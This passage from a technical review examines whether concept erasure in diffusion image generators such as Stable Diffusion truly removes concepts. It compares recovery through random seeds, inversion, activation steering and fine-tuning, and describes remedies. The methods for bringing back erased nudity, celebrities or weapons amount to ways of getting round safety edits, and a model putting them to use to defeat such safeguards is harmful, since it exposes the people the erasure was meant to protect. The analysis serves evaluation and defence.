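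The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 included several methods besides UCE, MACE, ESD and Receler. Forget-Me-Not weakens the denoiser's attention to the concept, and SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for the concept. EAP is designed to protect the concepts that an edit is most likely to damage, and ACE also trains the predictions the model makes without a prompt.

| Method | Flagged with the fixed seed | Flagged with 20 seeds | Flagged with new seeds after passing the first |
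|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Re-emergence was between 1% and 25% for every edited model except Forget-Me-Not, where it reached 55%. Komaei Koma and colleagues emphasise the 55% figure, but Forget-Me-Not had hardly erased anything in the first place.

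The first two columns are almost the same for most methods. One seed per prompt therefore gave a fairly good estimate of a method's average failure rate, but it was a poor test of any particular prompt. With UCE, the model failed on a third of all pictures, and still failed on a quarter of the pictures from prompts whose first picture had passed.

These results came without a search, from prompts that asked for the concept and starting noise that was random as usual, so nobody had put a picture of the concept into it. They are direct evidence that the edited models can still generate what the edits were meant to erase. They don't show whether the edits worked by avoidance or by incomplete removal, since either could leave some seeds for which the edit fails.

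### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that an edited model draws a cat for 2% of seeds when given a certain prompt. A developer who generates 20 pictures will see no cats 67% of the time and may conclude that the edit worked. Over 100 pictures, the probability of at least one cat is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87 .$$

The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ pictures are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5%, a common threshold in statistics, gives

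$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n .$$

| Clean pictures, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to one prompt with randomly chosen seeds. If a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen prompts with one seed each and sees no failures, the average failure rate over such prompts is probably below 0.3%, but a few of those prompts could still fail half the time.

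More seeds improve the estimate only for the inputs that the developer tries. A developer could generate thousands of cat-free pictures from the word "cat" and still not know that a learned vector produces a cat 70% of the time.

### Training on the seeds that fail

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the failures to the way developers train erased models. Methods such as ESD draw random seeds during training. Once the edit starts to work, most of those seeds no longer produce the concept, so training on them does little to fix the ones that still do. Training for longer would eventually cover more seeds, but it would also damage unrelated pictures more.

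Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, concentrates on the seeds that still fail. At each training step, the current model generates $N$ pictures from different seeds, and a classifier gives each picture a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept. The seed's weight in the erasure training is

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j + \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero once all the scores are close to zero. If four pictures score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25 and the weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. To save computation, the method trains only on the few seeds with the highest weights. The erasure objective itself stays the same.

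Adding this to four existing methods reduced the share of flagged pictures over 20 seeds:

| Method | Before | After | After passing the first seed: before | After passing the first seed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% | 5.0% | 7% | 2% |
| ACE | 12.3% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| EAP | 28.6% | 16.0% | 25% | 10% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 8.2% | 12% | 6% |

A model trained against a classifier might learn to draw the concept in ways that the classifier misses. The researchers therefore used a different detector to count the failures, and people who judged 2,000 pictures per method largely agreed with it. Failures also fell on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Two quality measures for other pictures improved with ESD and Receler and got slightly worse with EAP. With ACE, one improved and the other got worse.

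The results for objects were less clear. With the original methods, the erased object was already recognisable in no more than 1.2% of pictures. The new sampling lowered this from 1.2% to 1.0% for ESD, but the rates for the other three methods rose to between 0.7% and 1.3%. Accuracy on the objects that the developers wanted to keep improved from 72.5% to 79.9% for Receler, and by about a point or less for the other methods. When few seeds still produce the erased object, the main benefit of the new sampling seems to be that it avoids unnecessary changes.

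The remedy works only for methods that train over many seeds, which rules out UCE. Even with a suitable method, training and testing cover a limited number of seeds, and Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that both may miss extremely rare seeds that trigger the concept.

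## Whether recovery tests find the concept or supply it

Many recovery tests give the edited model a picture of the erased concept, a vector learned from such pictures, or internal activity copied from the original model. Lu and colleagues, for example, had the edited model finish pictures that the original model had begun. If the erased concept appears in the output of such a test, some of it may have come from what the test supplied, just as someone can trace a photograph of a cat without being able to draw one.

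An input can make a model generate a concept by picking out something the model's parameters already contain, or by supplying the content itself. Recovery is good evidence that the model has kept the concept only if the input mainly picks out what was already there.

### Running a generator backwards

Diffusion inversion is the technique that Weng and colleagues used to find starting noise for a picture of an erased concept. The program compresses the picture into its latent $z_0$ and goes through the denoising steps in reverse order. Rearranging the DDIM rule gives the noisier latent at each step:

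$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on how much noise each step contains. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the denoiser's prediction depends on it. Simple methods use the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces small errors that add up over the steps. More accurate methods adjust $z_t$ until the two sides match.

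People normally use inversion to edit photographs. When an edited model recreates an erased concept from the noise, this sounds like strong evidence that the model has kept it, but an extreme case shows why it may not be. Imagine a useless denoiser that always predicts zero noise. Each DDIM step then only rescales the latent, and the final result is

$$z_0 = \frac{z_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}} .$$

This denoiser has learned nothing, but it can reproduce any picture if it starts from $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$, a faint copy of the picture's latent, so it passes the test for every concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished picture's latent, so it can hold a complete compressed picture. A useful test therefore has to check whether the starting point resembles the random noise that the model normally receives.

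### Starting noise of ordinary likelihood

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, measured the quality of the reconstructed picture and the likelihood of the starting noise. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using six concepts: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity. Not every method covered every concept. The edited model received each picture's caption as well as the noise.

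Each number in ordinary starting noise comes from a standard normal distribution. The negative log-likelihood of a starting point $z$ with $D$ numbers is therefore

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 ,$$

and lower values mean a more likely starting point. Rusanovsky and colleagues calculated this for pictures of the erased concept and for ordinary reference photographs. They then measured how far each group's values were from those of random noise and divided the erased concept's distance by the reference group's. A ratio near 1 means that the starting noise for the erased concept is about as ordinary as the noise for other pictures. Successful erasure should give a high ratio.

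The appendix also gives results for the unedited model, which are essential for interpreting the test:

| Concept | Detected, unedited model | Detected, edited models | Ratio, unedited model | Ratio, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 96% | 96% | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 96% | 94–98% | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 82% | 80–86% | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Tench | 78% | 76–78% | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
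| Van Gogh's style | 88% | 88% | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
| Nudity | 100% | 100% | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |

The edited models reconstructed the pictures almost exactly as well as the unedited one. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased concepts persist. They also tested five pictures per concept, found at least ten widely separated starting points for each picture, and suggest that complete erasure may be impossible in practice. They did not estimate how often random noise would land near one of these points, which is what matters in ordinary use.

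The near-identical scores could mean that the nine methods left the ability to draw these concepts almost intact, or that the test does not detect what they removed. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' test with ordinary prompts, SalUn was far more effective than Forget-Me-Not, but here both score 96% for churches. The difference between them may lie entirely in how the models respond to text, but a test on which every method matches the unedited model cannot measure a partial loss.

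Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether inversion can reproduce any image. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model reproduced the scrambled picture much less accurately, and the starting noise was less likely. When they put the squares of the reconstruction back in order, a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. This shows that inversion depends on what the model has learned about natural pictures, but not necessarily on what it has learned about churches, because a scrambled picture is unlike any photograph.

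Another weakness of the likelihood measure is that it depends on $z$ only through its length, $\lVert z \rVert$. Two starting points of the same length are therefore equally likely, even if one contains a faint picture of a church. The most likely starting point is a list of zeros, from which the model produces a poor picture, as the researchers note.

### A random network that passes

Xiang and colleagues developed TINA, a version of the test that uses no text. Edited models resist inversion when the prompt names the erased concept, so TINA uses an empty prompt and corrects the errors that build up at each step. In their March 2026 paper, they conclude that TINA's success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts".

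In August 2026, the same team published a control experiment that undermines this conclusion. Xiang and colleagues applied TINA to a denoiser with random parameters, which had never learned from a picture. They used 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of a celebrity, and counted how often a classifier recognised the style or the person in the reconstruction:

| Method applied to the random network | Van Gogh's style | Celebrity's face |
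|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noisy picture | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

By the March standard, a network that had learned nothing would have "remembered" the celebrity in 88% of cases.

Xiang and colleagues found that the random network's latents had abnormal lengths. Adding ordinary noise to a picture gives a latent whose expected squared length is

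$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t \rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, D .$$

This value normally rises towards $D$ as the noise increases. During inversion, it roughly followed the expected curve for Stable Diffusion's latents. For the random network's latents it fell, much as it would for the zero-noise denoiser, whose latents would shrink to a faint copy of the picture.

The improved method, TINA+, adds a consistency condition that penalises the search when the squared length falls far below its expected value, measured in standard deviations. It also starts from a picture with some ordinary noise added, because the calculation is unstable when there is almost no noise. The added noise reduced the false recoveries, but only the consistency condition eliminated them.

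### What survives across twelve methods

With the condition in place, TINA+ still recovered erased concepts from models edited with twelve different methods. Each comparison covered at most eight of the twelve, and most used 50 pictures per concept. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept:

| Concept | AdvUnlearn | ESD | STEREO | Average of eight methods | Average for the best prompt-based test |
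|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 92.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 89.5% | 49.8% |
| Parachute | 88.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 88.5% | 56.8% |
| Garbage truck | 80.0% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 79.3% | 39.3% |
| Tench | 80.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 32.3% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68.0% | 60.0% | 46.0% | 66.8% | 46.9% |
| Nudity | 92.4% | 86.4% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 57.5% |

The gap between prompt-based tests and TINA+ is largest for erasure methods that resist adversarial prompts. After STEREO erased three celebrities, none of the five prompt-based tests recovered any of them, but TINA+ recovered them in 46% to 94% of cases. TINA+ also worked on PixArt-α, a transformer generator. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from it, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

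These tables don't include the unedited model, but AdvUnlearn is a rough substitute because its standard form edits only the text encoder. Testing it with an empty prompt should therefore measure something close to the original denoiser. ESD scored lower than AdvUnlearn for all six concepts, and STEREO scored lower for five. Some differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern suggests that both methods slightly reduced the denoiser's ability to reconstruct the concept, though most of its ability to pass this test remained.

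It is harder to say whether that is an ability to draw churches. The consistency condition checks only the length of the latent, the same property that Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood measures, although it does so at every step. The control is an untrained network. A model trained on everything except churches would have learned about walls, towers and sky, and could remove noise from pictures in general. Its latents might well have normal lengths, and it might reconstruct a church from suitable noise. TINA+ therefore makes it unlikely that the noise supplied the whole image, but the noise could still have specified the church while the denoiser filled in familiar parts.

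Xiang and colleagues also examined activity deep inside models edited with ESD. The starting noise for four kinds of object looked alike in a two-dimensional plot, but the activity it caused formed four separate groups. The researchers consider this consistent with the models still representing the concepts. However, the prompt was empty, so the information that distinguished one picture from another must already have been in the noise, even though the plot did not show it.

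### Adding activity from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a test that uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder to add a small part of the original model's internal activity to the edited model, instead of giving it a picture.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the activity at one position in the unfinished image, the autoencoder finds a list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, such that

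$$h \approx W f + b .$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, and $b$ is a constant. Ideally a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as fur, but training does not guarantee this.

To find the features for cats, the researchers compared prompts that differed only in the animal, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. They selected 30 features that responded strongly to the cat in the original model but only weakly in the edited one. The original model's average responses for these features gave a direction $v$, which they added to the edited model's activity:

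$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The strength $\alpha$ and the direction stayed fixed for every test prompt, seed and image position. The edited model's parameters didn't change, and the test scenes differed from those used to find the direction. As a control, the researchers assigned the same feature strengths to randomly chosen features.

The experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 covered thirteen concepts and six methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. The table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found the concept:

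| Kind of concept | Combinations | Original model | Edited model with selected features | Edited model with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Nudity | 5 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| All | 67 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

These figures come from the better of two rules for choosing the layers. The other rule gave an average of 0.21 for the selected features, again compared with 0.02 for random ones.

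Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the selected features did significantly better than the random ones, by at least 20 percentage points. Under one or both rules, this happened in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. Monet's style was not recovered for any method.

The low recovery rates for styles do not prove that the methods removed those styles. A simpler direction, the average difference in all activity rather than in selected features, recovered styles at a rate of 0.37. For Monet's style after ESD-u, it succeeded in 88% of pictures where the selected features had failed completely. Those pictures had Monet's brushwork but not his composition.

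Some successes were incomplete as well. For four of the methods, the detector found a bicycle in every test picture, but the pictures often consisted of repeated bicycle frames that had replaced the person in the prompt. The failures included pictures that were filled with cat fur but had no cat, and a white animal with Pikachu's ears.

### What the added direction contributes

The direction contributes information about the concept, since adding it can produce cats even when the prompt asks for something else. Shi and colleagues took a model with cats erased and added the cat direction while prompting for a dog. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without the direction, and the number of pictures with dogs fell from 32 to 20.

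The researchers added the same direction at every position in the image, so it contains no information about a cat's outline or where its ears go. The edited model had to provide the shape, and when it failed, the result was fur without an animal. The recovered cats are therefore better evidence that the model can still draw cats than a picture reconstructed from specially calculated noise would be.

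It is not surprising that an ability remains after most of the methods, since five of the six changed only the denoiser's cross-attention layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small network that compresses and reconstructs lists of features, points out that freezing the part that forms a representation preserves it by construction. Similarly, adding a direction beyond the edited layers partly tests components that the methods did not change.

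ESD-u is the exception, since it changes the other layers instead. After ESD-u, the selected features recovered cats in at most 10% of pictures, compared with 62% to 81% for the other five methods. Fire hydrants came back in 18% of pictures, but trucks came back in 79% and bicycles in 100%. Changing more of the denoiser seems to help for some objects, but not reliably.

### Weaker results in fresh tests

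Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because test results had influenced some of their choices. They therefore ran new tests in which they fixed the method before generating any test pictures.

For cats erased with UCE, the direction brought back a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with 0 of 48 for a random direction. This was below the study's own threshold of 20 percentage points and far below the 76% in the main experiment. The result may be lower partly because the fresh test kept every case, including those in which the original model had not produced a clear cat. Only 21 of the original model's 48 pictures passed the detector's strict threshold. But human judges, shown a sample of 20 pictures per condition, recognised a cat in 12 of those made with the direction and 2 of those made with a random one.

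The test on FLUX was weaker still. The researchers erased a dog breed, the English springer, using Zhang and colleagues' Double Projections method. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected direction, 8 of 48 with a random direction and 6 of 48 with no intervention. The three-picture difference between the selected and random directions could easily be chance, although the detector's average confidence also rose slightly more with the selected direction. The result provides little evidence about newer generators, since it covers one breed and one erasure method.

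The recovery rate also depended heavily on the rule for choosing features. In another comparison on the same 48 cat cases, the edited model produced 8 cats with the audit's own rule. With a rule from SAeUron, an erasure method that also uses sparse autoencoders, it produced 21, as many as the original model. The edited model was the same both times, so a recovery rate does not measure how much of a concept the model has kept. Shi and colleagues say this amount "remains unresolved".

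### Ranking the evidence by what the test supplies

A rough calculation shows how much the tests differ. Choosing five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most

$$5 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 78 \text{ bits},$$

about as much as ten characters of plain text. That is far too little to contain a detailed picture of a cat, so if an optimised prompt brings one back, most of the picture must come from the model. Starting noise, with its 16,384 numbers, could contain a whole compressed picture.

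The table ranks the tests from the least supplied to the most, which is also roughly from the strongest evidence of retention to the weakest:

| Test | What it supplies | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with new random seeds | A request in words | The detector made a mistake |
| Optimised prompt | A choice of tokens | The tokens describe the concept through its parts |
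| Learned token vector | Hundreds of numbers that fit example pictures | The vector contains some of the concept's appearance |
| Fixed direction from the original model | The strengths of a few dozen features | The direction replaces what the edit removed |
| Partly finished picture | A rough layout from the original model | The edited model only adds detail |
| Starting noise from inversion | Thousands of numbers that fit one picture | The noise contains the picture |
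| Retraining on pictures of the concept | New parameters | The model learns the concept again |

The order in the middle is debatable because the numbers are not directly comparable. It also matters whether one input works in many situations. A single learned vector can produce different cats with different seeds, and it cannot contain all of those pictures. Inversion calculates new starting noise for each picture and returns that same picture. Inversion is therefore less useful for misuse than a learned vector, because the user must already have the picture.

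Recovery tests that give the model more information usually recover the erased concept more often. Across Shi and colleagues' 67 combinations, optimised prompts had an average recovery rate of 0.42, and learned vectors 0.66. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, a learned vector recovered the tench, a fish, from a model edited with STEREO in 2% of cases, while TINA+ recovered it in 66%. The difference could mean that the model still represents the tench but text cannot reach that representation, or that the starting noise supplied much of the image of the fish.

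A recovery test can supply more information and still fail. In a few cases, Shi and colleagues replaced the edited model's activity in selected layers with the original model's activity at every step. This recovered cats in 92% of pictures from a model edited with UCE, but never recovered Van Gogh's style from a model edited with ESD-x. A learned vector recovered that style in every picture, so a failed test may have used the wrong layers.

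Retraining comes last because it changes the model being tested. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restores erased concepts by fine-tuning edited models on pictures of those concepts, and treats the recovery as a sign that the representations had remained largely intact. But Ren and colleagues' model, which had been trained on photos and no paintings, also learned painters' styles from a few examples. Recovery after training on an unrelated subject is better evidence that the concept remained, because that training includes no pictures of it.

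### The missing comparison

The best way to separate retention from supply would be to run the same test on three models: the original, the edited model, and one trained in the same way but without any pictures of the concept. Let $r_o$, $r_e$ and $r_n$ be their recovery rates. The share of the original model's advantage that survives the edit is

$$\frac{r_e - r_n}{r_o - r_n} .$$

Suppose a test recovers churches from the original model in 92% of cases and from the edited model in 90%. If a model trained without images of churches scores 20% on the same test, the edited model has kept about 97% of the original's advantage over that model. If the model trained without churches scores 88%, the share is 50%, but that figure depends on differences of only a few points, and the test barely measures knowledge of churches. If it scores 90% or more, the edited model's result is no evidence that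 it retained the concept.

The share would describe performance on one test rather than the amount of knowledge in the parameters. The control also takes a lot of work, because it requires training a second generator on data with nearly every church removed. None of the three teams that studied inversion and added activity included such a model, and a literature search found no such comparison for an image generator. Ren and colleagues' photo-only model would be a natural starting point for testing painting styles.

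The nearest comparison comes from image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a classifier already trained on a large, general collection of pictures and trained it to recognise ten categories, including birds. They then applied twelve unlearning methods, one of which was to start again from the general classifier and train it without the bird pictures. Like Shi and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders to put features from the original classifier into the new one.

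The retrained classifier did not correctly label any test picture of a bird until the researchers added features from a classifier that could recognise birds. Its accuracy on birds then rose to between 96% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that the retrained classifier still had useful features for birds from its earlier, general training. That is plausible, but the added features may have supplied part of the answer. The retrained classifier had probably also seen birds during its general training, so it is not a true example of a model without the concept.

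One method did score zero throughout. It resets some of the layers, which may remove what the classifier knows about birds. The reset may also leave the new layers unable to use features from the old classifier, and then even a model that still recognised birds in its own way could fail the test.

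## Whether erased concepts return after further training

People who download an open-weight model often train it further before using it, a process called fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune existing models for a new subject, style or language because building a generator from scratch is expensive. Hobbyists do it to make avatars and fan art. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose parameters they keep private. An erasure therefore has to survive later fine-tuning, usually by people with no interest in the erased concept.

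### What DreamBooth and LoRA change

DreamBooth teaches a model one particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a handful of photographs. It pairs them with a prompt that contains a rare token. It also trains on ordinary pictures of dogs, so that the model doesn't draw every dog as that one. If $c_s$ is the prompt for the subject and $c_k$ the prompt for its general kind, the training error is

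$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c_s)) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c_k)) \rVert^2 .$$

Both terms are the usual noise-prediction error, each calculated on a different set of pictures, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Neither term penalises the model if an erased concept comes back.

LoRA limits how training can change a model's parameters. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small addition $\Delta W$, of the same kind as MACE's adapters. People can combine LoRA with DreamBooth, because DreamBooth instead determines what the model trains on.

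### Retraining on the erased concept

The retraining tests in *Erased or Dormant?* cover ten kinds of object, including churches and golf balls, which ESD or UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One test used DreamBooth with pictures of the object. The other reversed ESD's training objective, so that it pushed the model towards the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object:

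| Erasure method | Unedited model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Some of this recovery was probably new learning, because some results exceed the unedited model's. After UCE and then DreamBooth, chain saws appeared in 98.5% of generated pictures, compared with 77.3% before any erasure, so the DreamBooth training pictures must have contributed. In the reversed ESD test, the formula suggests that the original model supplied the training targets, so the edited model may have relearned the concept from those targets.

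### Retraining on other things

Fine-tuning on pictures that don't show the erased concept largely avoids this problem. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. They compared seven erasure methods, including three not yet described here. SDD is similar to ESD, EraseDiff also retrains the denoiser, and SHS, like SalUn, retrains only the most relevant parameters. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concepts:

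| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Objects, before fine-tuning | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

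The celebrity results are strong evidence that the models had kept some information about what the erased celebrities look like. Pictures of other people can improve a model's portraits in general, but they can't teach it what a missing actor looks like. The EraseDiff result is especially clear, because the edited model drew none of the erased celebrities before fine-tuning and more than two-thirds afterwards. The SalUn and SDD results are less informative because those methods had not erased the celebrities well. Recovery was weaker for the character Iron Man, who returned in 37% of pictures after EraseDiff, 10% after ESD and none after UCE.

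Some erased objects returned even when the prompt didn't mention them. For example, one fine-tuned model drew a car, which had been erased, when prompted for an aeroplane. Erased objects returned unprompted with four of the methods, including UCE, so testing only with prompts for the erased object can miss some of these cases.

*Erased but Recoverable* uses training pictures that are further removed from the erased concepts. Its researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used DreamBooth to teach the edited models one particular dog from four photographs. The comparison includes SPM, which erases with a very small adapter, and Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as text. ResAlign and SHACE are designed to withstand fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates on prompts that nobody had optimised, before and after the dog training:

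| Method | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% → 30% | 52% → 83% | 32% → 40% |
| SPM | 22% → 24% | 44% → 58% | 42% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

Four photographs of a dog contain no information about guns, so the rise from 2% to 24% for ESD is hard to explain unless the model had kept much of what it needed to draw guns. Many of the other changes are small. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so the rise from 2% to 8% for Van Gogh's style may be only three extra pictures. With one set of adversarial prompts, the rate at which the ESD model drew guns fell from 47% before the dog training to 24% afterwards.

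Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in FLUX.1-dev. They fine-tuned it on Pokémon drawings that had no signatures. When prompts asked for a signature, the share of pictures that had one rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 25% after. This is weaker evidence about erasure because the developer has not disclosed whether or how it suppressed signatures.

### Why surviving fine-tuning is not the same as removal

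UCE resisted fine-tuning better than most methods in the celebrity and object tests. But Lu and colleagues found that a learned token vector made a UCE-edited model draw the erased object 71% of the time. So an edit can survive harmless fine-tuning even when the model can still draw the concept.

How well UCE keeps an erased concept from returning also depends on the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that UCE works well for concepts tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name. Nudity is not tied to particular words, and the rate of nudity after UCE nearly doubled when the model learned to generate the dog.

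*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well eleven methods still suppressed unsafe content after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary captioned photographs. RECE (0.98) and UCE (0.94) were the most robust, and AdvUnlearn (0.16) and Forget-Me-Not (0.15) were the least, though the scores are most useful as a ranking. UCE's average score fell to 0.57 when the fine-tuning captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. UCE did better than ESD on Stable Diffusion 3 as well as on older generators.

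LoRA disturbed most of the erasures less than full fine-tuning did. STEREO's score, for example, was 0.92 with LoRA and 0.38 with full fine-tuning. UCE was an exception, with a lower score under LoRA. Full fine-tuning improved the measured quality of ordinary pictures for all eleven methods, so a developer who checked only picture quality could easily miss the returning content.

### What brings the concept back

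Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a highly simplified denoiser, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $W z_t$. Let $P$ project onto the directions that represent the erased concept, and suppose that the erasure was perfect, so $PW = 0$. If $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $z_t z_t^{\top}$ over the new training data, the gradient of the noise-prediction error is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = 2\bigl(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; I\bigr),$$

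and its part in the erased directions is

$$P\,\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; P .$$

Further training pushes a model to recover erased directions, whatever the new pictures show, because the noise added in training points in every direction and a model that ignores some directions predicts the noise there badly. The researchers themselves emphasise the overlap between the erased directions and those that the new pictures train, and conclude that any overlap makes some recovery inevitable.

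The simplified model shows why training on harmless pictures can weaken an erasure. However, it has no prompts, and it regains only a general ability to remove noise, which is much less than the ability to draw a particular celebrity. It also can't explain why real models erased with UCE differ so much from those erased with ESD.

To find out why erased concepts return, Kim and colleagues used ESD to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, stored the edit as a LoRA addition, and then trained a second addition on Pokémon drawings. When they subtracted the second addition from the original model, the example pictures contained less nudity. The second addition had apparently learned to cancel the first as well as to produce cartoons. Unsafe pictures also became more common early in the fine-tuning, before the model had adopted the cartoon style.

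Their remedy, Modular LoRA, detaches the safety edit during fine-tuning, so that there is nothing to cancel, and adds it back afterwards:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{edit}} + \Delta W_{\text{new}} .$$

In tests on three collections of cartoon images, 4.5% of pictures generated with ESD showed exposed body parts before fine-tuning. This rose to an average of 17.1% after ordinary LoRA training, but only to 6.1% with the detachable edit. For Van Gogh's style, CLIP similarity rose from 0.171 to 0.199 with ordinary LoRA training and fell to 0.165 with the detachable edit.

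The drawback is that the fine-tuning has to start from the unedited model. A company that trains models for its customers can do this privately, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to publish the parameters that the erasure was meant to replace.

### Leaving some attention heads unchanged

SHACE, the method proposed in *Erased but Recoverable*, controls where the erasure goes. Fine-tuning changes some attention heads more than others. To find the most stable heads, the researchers fine-tuned an unedited model on harmless subjects and compared each head's output before and after. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are the $r$ main directions of a head's output at the two times, their similarity is

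$$\frac{\lVert U_0^{\top} U \rVert_F^2}{r},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_0^{\top}U$. The similarity is 1 if fine-tuning preserves the space that these directions span and 0 if it replaces it with a perpendicular one. The ranking also takes into account how much the strength of the output changes.

The researchers then fine-tuned models that had already undergone erasure. The 30 most stable heads ended up closer to their original behaviour than random or low-ranked heads did. *Erased but Recoverable* interprets this as stable heads drifting back towards the original model, which would undo any part of an erasure stored in them. But the comparison measures the distance only after fine-tuning, so the erasure may instead have changed these heads less to begin with.

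SHACE freezes the 30 most stable cross-attention heads while it erases the concept, so the edit has to go elsewhere. The researchers also tried freezing other heads. The table shows how often guns appeared before and after the dog training:

| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
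| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

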